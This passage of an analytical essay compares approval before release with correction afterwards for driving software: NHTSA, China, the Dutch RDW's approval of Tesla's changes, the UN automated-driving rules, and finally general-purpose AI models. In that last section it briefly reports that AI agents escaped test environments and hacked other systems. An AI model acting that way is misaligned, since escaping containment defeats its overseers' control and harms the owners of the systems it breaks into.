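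Here NHTSA decides which changes in operation are significant, since the company may not go beyond its current permission. NHTSA tailors each authorisation to the company and to what its system can already do, but the notice sets no general level of proof for expanding a service. The law requires public comment on exemption applications, but the notice mentions no such step for later authorisations. A company could therefore face public scrutiny when its service is small and much less when it expands.

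Limits on where and how vehicles operate also do not control the software. Unless NHTSA adds a condition about retraining, a company could replace its network every week without leaving its permitted area. The arrangement applies only to companies that need an exemption, so it does not cover Tesla's self-certified Cybercab.

### China's filing requirement

China checks updates more directly. In February 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator told carmakers to file over-the-air updates with the government before releasing them. An update that adds automated driving needs the ministry's approval. In April 2025, after the fatal Xiaomi crash, the ministry told carmakers to test updates thoroughly, release them less often and stop testing unfinished driver-assistance software on customers. A mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates, similar in purpose to Regulation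 156, took effect in January 2026.

Releasing fewer updates gives makers and officials more time to examine each one. But each update then contains more changes, which makes a new fault harder to trace, and drivers wait longer for corrections.

### The Dutch decision of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, RDW announced that it had approved changes to Tesla's system. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla had requested them. The best-known changes renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving and cut the permitted excess over the speed limit from 50% to 10%. ETSC (2026) had argued in September that the speed function broke UN and EU rules.

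IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, lists more of the changes, such as turning other speed-related functions off by default. Tesla delivers the changes over the air to cars with its HW4 computer. RDW found that they would not harm the way the system works or the car drives, and would have no unexpected effects. It concluded that the existing approval still applied without amendment, and it informed nine other EU countries that had accepted the approval.

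That conclusion seems reasonable, because the lower cap cuts the car's kinetic energy by 46% at the highest speed a driver can select. The system could already drive at the lower speeds, so the earlier tests should still be relevant. The new limit is also a written rule that an inspector can check by setting the maximum excess, driving through a few speed zones and restarting the car to confirm that the excess returns to zero.

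If Tesla had instead retrained the network that recognises traffic lights, the system's name, settings, manual and description in the approval documents could all have stayed the same, but the car might have behaved differently at every junction. Such retraining deserves much closer examination than the November changes, but it is far less visible to drivers, journalists and officials. An authority could therefore treat the retraining of any safety-critical network as significant unless the maker shows otherwise.

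### What monthly reports can reveal

According to Electrek, Tesla originally had to report safety-critical incidents and, at least once a year, the system's performance. RDW has since required monthly reports "for the time being". If Tesla changed the software every month, a yearly report would mix the results of 12 versions, and a bad version could be in use for most of a year before RDW saw the figures.

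Monthly reports can reveal a change in the rate of fairly common events. Dutch cars had driven 24 million kilometres with the system by mid-June, or roughly 11 million a month. Suppose a certain kind of minor crash happens once per million kilometres, and an update doubles the rate. There would then be about 22 such crashes a month instead of 11, and RDW would probably notice.

If an update doubled the rate of a crash that normally happens once per 100 million kilometres, a month would still pass without one about 80% of the time. Monthly reports are therefore much better at revealing an update that causes frequent minor errors than one that causes occasional deaths. They would be more useful if they included near misses, the number of times drivers had to take over, and the distance driven with each software version.

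NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reported on 1 December that RDW had recorded no relevant incidents requiring it to intervene since April. The statement included no figures for distance driven or driver interventions, so outsiders cannot tell whether any update has made the system better or worse.

### Withdrawing a bad update

Regulation 156 requires a car to be able to return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, if an update fails or stops partway. This protects a driver whose car loses its connection during installation. The requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly. In that case, the maker's records help officials find the affected cars, and RDW can investigate or impose measures on the maker.

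The American regimes rely mainly on recalls. The FDA can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, though makers usually act first. NHTSA generally has to establish a safety defect before it can force a carmaker to withdraw an update. If a problem arose with an exempted vehicle, it could also narrow the vehicle's operational authorisation, for example to lower speeds. In China, a maker that uses an update to correct a safety defect must file the update as a recall with the market regulator.

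Restoring the old version is not always safe either, because it brings back the errors the update fixed. In the example of the 10,000 scenes, it would remove 50 new errors and bring back 150 old ones. Restoring the old version may still be the right choice if the new errors endanger cyclists and the old ones mostly caused needless braking.

Makers can switch off driver assistance and leave the owner with a working car, which is an advantage over flight software. A regulator could require makers to have this option ready before each release and to update a small share of the fleet first. If 400 of the 40,000 Dutch cars received an update first, they would cover about 110,000 kilometres in a month at the average rate. By the rule of three, a month without an event would rule out only faults that occur more often than about once every 37,000 kilometres. That distance is enough to reveal an obvious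 failure at left turns before the other 39,600 cars receive the update, but far too short to measure the effect on deaths.

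## Choosing between approval before release and correction afterwards

A regulator that can spot a bad update within weeks, and make the manufacturer withdraw it, has less need to approve the product first. But if the first sign of a fault is an airliner crash, correction comes too late for the people on board. The choice depends mainly on how severe and reversible the harm is, how soon it shows, whether anyone can write down the requirements, whether the manufacturer can fix the product remotely, and who bears the risk until it does.

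| | Stability control | Flight software | Driver assistance | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | A crash can kill a few people | A crash can kill hundreds | A crash can kill a few people, but millions of cars may share the fault | Usually slight, possibly catastrophic |
| Written requirements | Yes, with numbers | Mostly | Yes for driver monitoring, only partly for driving | For narrow tasks only |
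| Time before harm shows | Years, through crash statistics | Often one or two crashes | Weeks for common errors, years for rare ones | Hours to years, and some misuse may never come to light |
| Remote repair | Rarely | No | Usually | Only while the developer controls every copy |
| People at risk | Occupants and other road users | Passengers, crew and people on the ground | Occupants and other road users | Users and anyone their actions affect |

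Flight software is the best candidate for approval before release because the harm from a failure is severe and irreversible, passengers cannot judge the risk, and officials can check the software against written requirements. Stability control is just as easy to specify, but a car whose system works poorly is usually no worse than an older car without one, so a published test and the threat of a recall are probably enough.

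Makers can fix driver-assistance systems remotely and drivers soon report common faults, which favours correction after release. But rare faults can kill people for years before investigators see a pattern, which favours approval before release. The lack of written requirements is a problem for both regimes.

### The cost of waiting

Defenders of the American approach argue that industry usually invents safety features before any regulator thinks of requiring them. For example, NHTSA could measure the benefits of stability control only because carmakers were already selling it. But Mercedes-Benz introduced stability control in 1995 in Germany, where cars needed official approval before sale, so approval does not necessarily prevent invention.

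Delaying release can also lead to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, compared allowing automated cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios modelled, partly because cars improve faster once they are in use.

A simple calculation shows what this argument depends on. Suppose a new system has a probability p of being good. A good system prevents G deaths a year, while a bad one causes B deaths a year until someone corrects it after T years. An official review would take D years and always reach the right answer. Releasing the system first then saves more lives on average if:

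p × G × D > (1 − p) × B × T

Here are some invented figures, with p at 80%, a review of 1.5 years and 3 years to correct a bad system:

| | Deaths prevented by early release | Deaths caused by early release |
|---|---|---|
| G = 100, B = 100 | 0.8 × 100 × 1.5 = 120 | 0.2 × 100 × 3 = 60 |
| G = 100, B = 300 | 120 | 0.2 × 300 × 3 = 180 |
| G = 0, B = 100 | 0 | 60 |

The last row matters most for driver assistance. IIHS found that early partial automation did not reduce crashes, and if G is close to zero, delaying release causes almost no additional deaths. The argument for early release is much stronger for Waymo's driverless cars, which have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

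### People who never agreed to take part

The calculation counts every death equally, but some critics object that bystanders never agreed to be test subjects. A Tesla owner chooses to turn on FSD, whereas the pedestrian killed in poor visibility in November 2023 made no such choice. Crowell reports that the National Safety Council, an American safety organisation, argued that unproven technology "should not be able to operate on public roads" where conditions are unpredictable.

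Pedestrians do not consent to human drivers either, including learners, and they benefit from automated cars if those cars are safer for them. This is a reasonable reply, but it requires evidence about pedestrians specifically, because a system could reduce total deaths by protecting its occupants while hitting more people on foot.

Nobody can ask every pedestrian for consent, so the practical substitute is a public authority that examines the evidence on their behalf and can stop the trial. Europe has such an authority for driver assistance, though it publishes little of the evidence. In the United States, NHTSA can intervene only after the trial has begun.

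### Staged approval, as for drugs

London and Danks, in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), propose approving automated vehicles in stages, much as the FDA does with drugs. They argue that an ordinary performance standard assumes a known context, as when a brake test specifies the speed and road surface. An automated car has to work out for itself whether it is approaching roadworks or a school, and nobody can list all such contexts in advance. Doctors prescribing a new drug similarly do not know everything about a patient that might change its effect.

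The regulator would therefore approve a combination of hardware, software and conditions of use. A lorry that carries parcels from an airport to a few depots would need a new evaluation before it could deliver to addresses throughout a city, even if its software had not changed.

| Stage | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Early-phase testing | Simulation and closed tracks | Find out where the vehicle works and where it fails |
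| Transitional testing | Public roads under close control, from easy conditions to hard ones | Check the predictions and discover unexpected situations |
| Confirmatory testing | Ordinary roads, at first with trained engineers supervising | Measure reliability over time |

London and Danks would let the regulator block sales until a vehicle met the required benchmarks, demand all the developer's data in confidence, and order changes after approval. They consider a claim of two million miles without an accident "relatively uninformative" unless the developer shows what kinds of situations the car encountered.

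They accept that their plan would slow some development. But they argue that while buyers can punish the maker of an unreliable phone by choosing another, unreliable cars injure people before buyers can react. A few dangerous products could also destroy public trust in the good ones. On consent, they concede that the last stage is still an experiment on the public, but they argue that some learning has to happen on real roads, so it is better to have a regulator who can halt it.

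In American driver assistance, ordinary owners do much of the supervising that London and Danks give to trained engineers, and no official has to accept the results of earlier stages before they start. Both are fair criticisms of the current system. The comparison with drugs is weaker for updates, because an approved tablet contains the same molecule year after year. London and Danks want a new evaluation after any change, which no agency could manage for software that changes every month.

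### Dynamic certification

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr, Danks and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea into a permission that regulators keep revising. The permission lists pairs of a use and a context, such as delivering parcels in a suburb. Regulators can add or remove pairs based on testing, and a system can go back to an earlier stage.

Their example is a delivery drone that must land at once if it loses its wireless connection. The danger is that it lands on a delivery robot below. Connections fail more often in cities, where concrete buildings weaken the signal. Suppose the drone makes 100 moves per flight, the chance of losing the connection on each move is c, and there is a 2% chance that a robot is underneath when it lands. These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the paper's approach:

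P(hits robot) = (1 − (1 − c)¹⁰⁰) × 0.02

| Context | c | Chance of hitting a robot per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 0.01% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| City | 0.2% | About 1 in 280 |

If the regulator accepts up to one collision in 1,000 flights, it would allow the drone to fly in the suburb but not in the city. The designers could then redesign the drone to land only on roofs, where there are no robots, and apply again. They would learn this before building anything, when changes cost the least.

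NHTSA's revisable permissions for exempted vehicles use a similar idea. The idea is harder to apply to a car because the regulator would need a believable estimate of c for every way the software might fail. Bakirtzis and colleagues recognise that the FDA's procedures would not transfer directly to software, and cite the agency only as an "existence proof" that staged permission can work.

### The global regulation of June 2026

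On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, with support from the United States, China and the European Union. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions. One is a binding regulation for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. The other is a template that countries such as the United States may turn into domestic law. Both cover only Level 3 and above, so they don't apply to driver assistance.

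The rules combine checks before and after release. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the January draft, a company must:

- run a safety management system, with regular internal and external audits
- define where its vehicles can drive, including the roads, weather and light
- test them in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that the simulations are credible
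- submit a safety case
- monitor the vehicles in use and report safety problems to the authorities
- record data that investigators can retrieve.

A safety case connects approval before release with correction afterwards, which a single test before approval could not do. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars avoid pedestrians at night at least as well as a careful driver. In its safety case, the company argues that the sensors detect people early enough for the car to stop, and supports this with simulations and track tests. If monitoring later shows that the sensors detect people in rain much later than the company assumed in its simulations, it has to revise the argument, and perhaps the car.

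The rules require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than matching the average crash rate, which includes crashes by drunk and tired drivers. But the draft text sets no numbers, and includes requirements as broad as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the benchmark. One manufacturer could use crash statistics and another a model of a careful driver's behaviour, so they might meet quite different standards.

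The binding version is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported an expected wait of about a month, but a United Nations notice (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July to object. More than a fifth of the countries in the agreement would have to object to stop it.

In October, Japan raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from the camera image to the driving decision. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's mistakes or find their cause. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed auditing how manufacturers develop and change their AI, partly to avoid approving each new model again. That would be much quicker, but a company can follow a good process and still produce a bad model.

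The European Commission presented research that used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, from a study of human drivers, to spot danger before crashes happen. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. If such measures also work for automated cars, regulators could find faults sooner, which would reduce T in the calculation above and strengthen the case for early release.

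### AV STEP

The United States voted for the global rules, but NHTSA would have to write its own regulation to make them American law. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN text. One difficulty is that federal law requires objective standards, while a safety case depends on someone's judgement of an argument.

Two days after the vote, NHTSA withdrew its own proposal for a combined system. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary programme for automated vehicles, known as AV STEP. Companies that accepted independent assessments and public reporting could have gained exemptions from federal standards. National Law Review's *NHTSA Proposes National Voluntary Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Oversight* (2025) describes two levels of participation, depending on whether the vehicle needed a human supervisor.

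Industry groups said the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits of membership. Safety advocates wanted the programme to be compulsory. NHTSA concluded that few companies would join. Both criticisms arise because a company that can already put its cars on the road by certifying them itself gains little from volunteering for scrutiny, especially if it has something to hide.

NHTSA now relies more on exemptions, guidance and warnings. In July 2026 it began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance, which may cover safety cases and safety management. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a letter in which NHTSA warned developers that a vehicle unable to deal safely with emergency crews is "a danger to the general public". NHTSA threatened enforcement in the letter but set no standard, so a developer cannot know how much improvement would be enough.

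### Liability

Courts provide another correction after release. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla on Autopilot had killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla challenged the verdict.

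The total of $243 million is about 24 times what NHTSA could fine Tesla for ignoring one of its information requests for a year. Lawsuits can also make internal documents public. But this verdict came more than six years after the crash, and it does not establish how good other carmakers' driver monitoring must be. Juries may also disagree, and two in California sided with Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023.

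Approval before sale can weaken liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval of a medical device blocks many state-law claims that the device was unsafe. Federal vehicle law, by contrast, generally lets injured people sue even if the car met every standard. If Congress required approval for driving software, it would have to decide whether injured people could still sue the maker of an approved system.

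### General-purpose AI models

Writers have also proposed drug-style approval for AI. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that would keep certain dangerous algorithms off the market until developers showed that the algorithms were safe and effective for their intended use. In *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, applied lessons from the FDA to the large models behind chatbots. They proposed that developers should have to prove safety to a regulator before release and that checks should continue afterwards.

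The AI researcher Jeremy Howard opposed licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that a general-purpose model is more like a computer than a finished product, so nobody can guarantee that users will do no harm with it, and that licensing would concentrate power in the few companies that obtained licences. He proposed regulating harmful uses instead. This works well for a model that screens job applicants, because a regulator can examine that use, but less well where a single misuse could cause a catastrophe that punishing the user would not undo.

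The EU requires approval before cars are sold, but not before general-purpose AI models are released. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The Commission's role resembles NHTSA's more than RDW's, although the possible fines are far larger.

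The analogy with cars fails in several ways. A car has one main job, and a regulator can count crashes per mile and compare them with those of human drivers. A model that writes software, gives medical advice and drafts letters has no equivalent unit of use, and there is no single human whose performance it should match. Some users also deliberately try to make a model help them do harm, whereas few drivers want their car to crash. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

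A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can replace it for every user within hours, faster than any car recall. If the developer has published the model's weights, people can keep running their own copies despite a recall. For such models, the decision to release may be the last point at which a regulator can prevent harm.

Rules that apply only at the point of sale may come too late, because an AI model can cause harm before anyone sells it. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. A prototype car can also kill someone during testing, as Uber's did, but it cannot copy itself or break into computers in another country.

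Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants controls to start earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

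Sacks's concern is reasonable because expensive rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. But the same law would let the government stop Anthropic's own training, and outside evaluators would address the problem that arose when Boeing's employees checked Boeing's work. The power to block training would be the hardest part to use well. RDW could drive the car it was asked to approve, but officials deciding whether to block training would have to predict the abilities of a model that did not yet exist, mainly from tests of earlier, weaker models.
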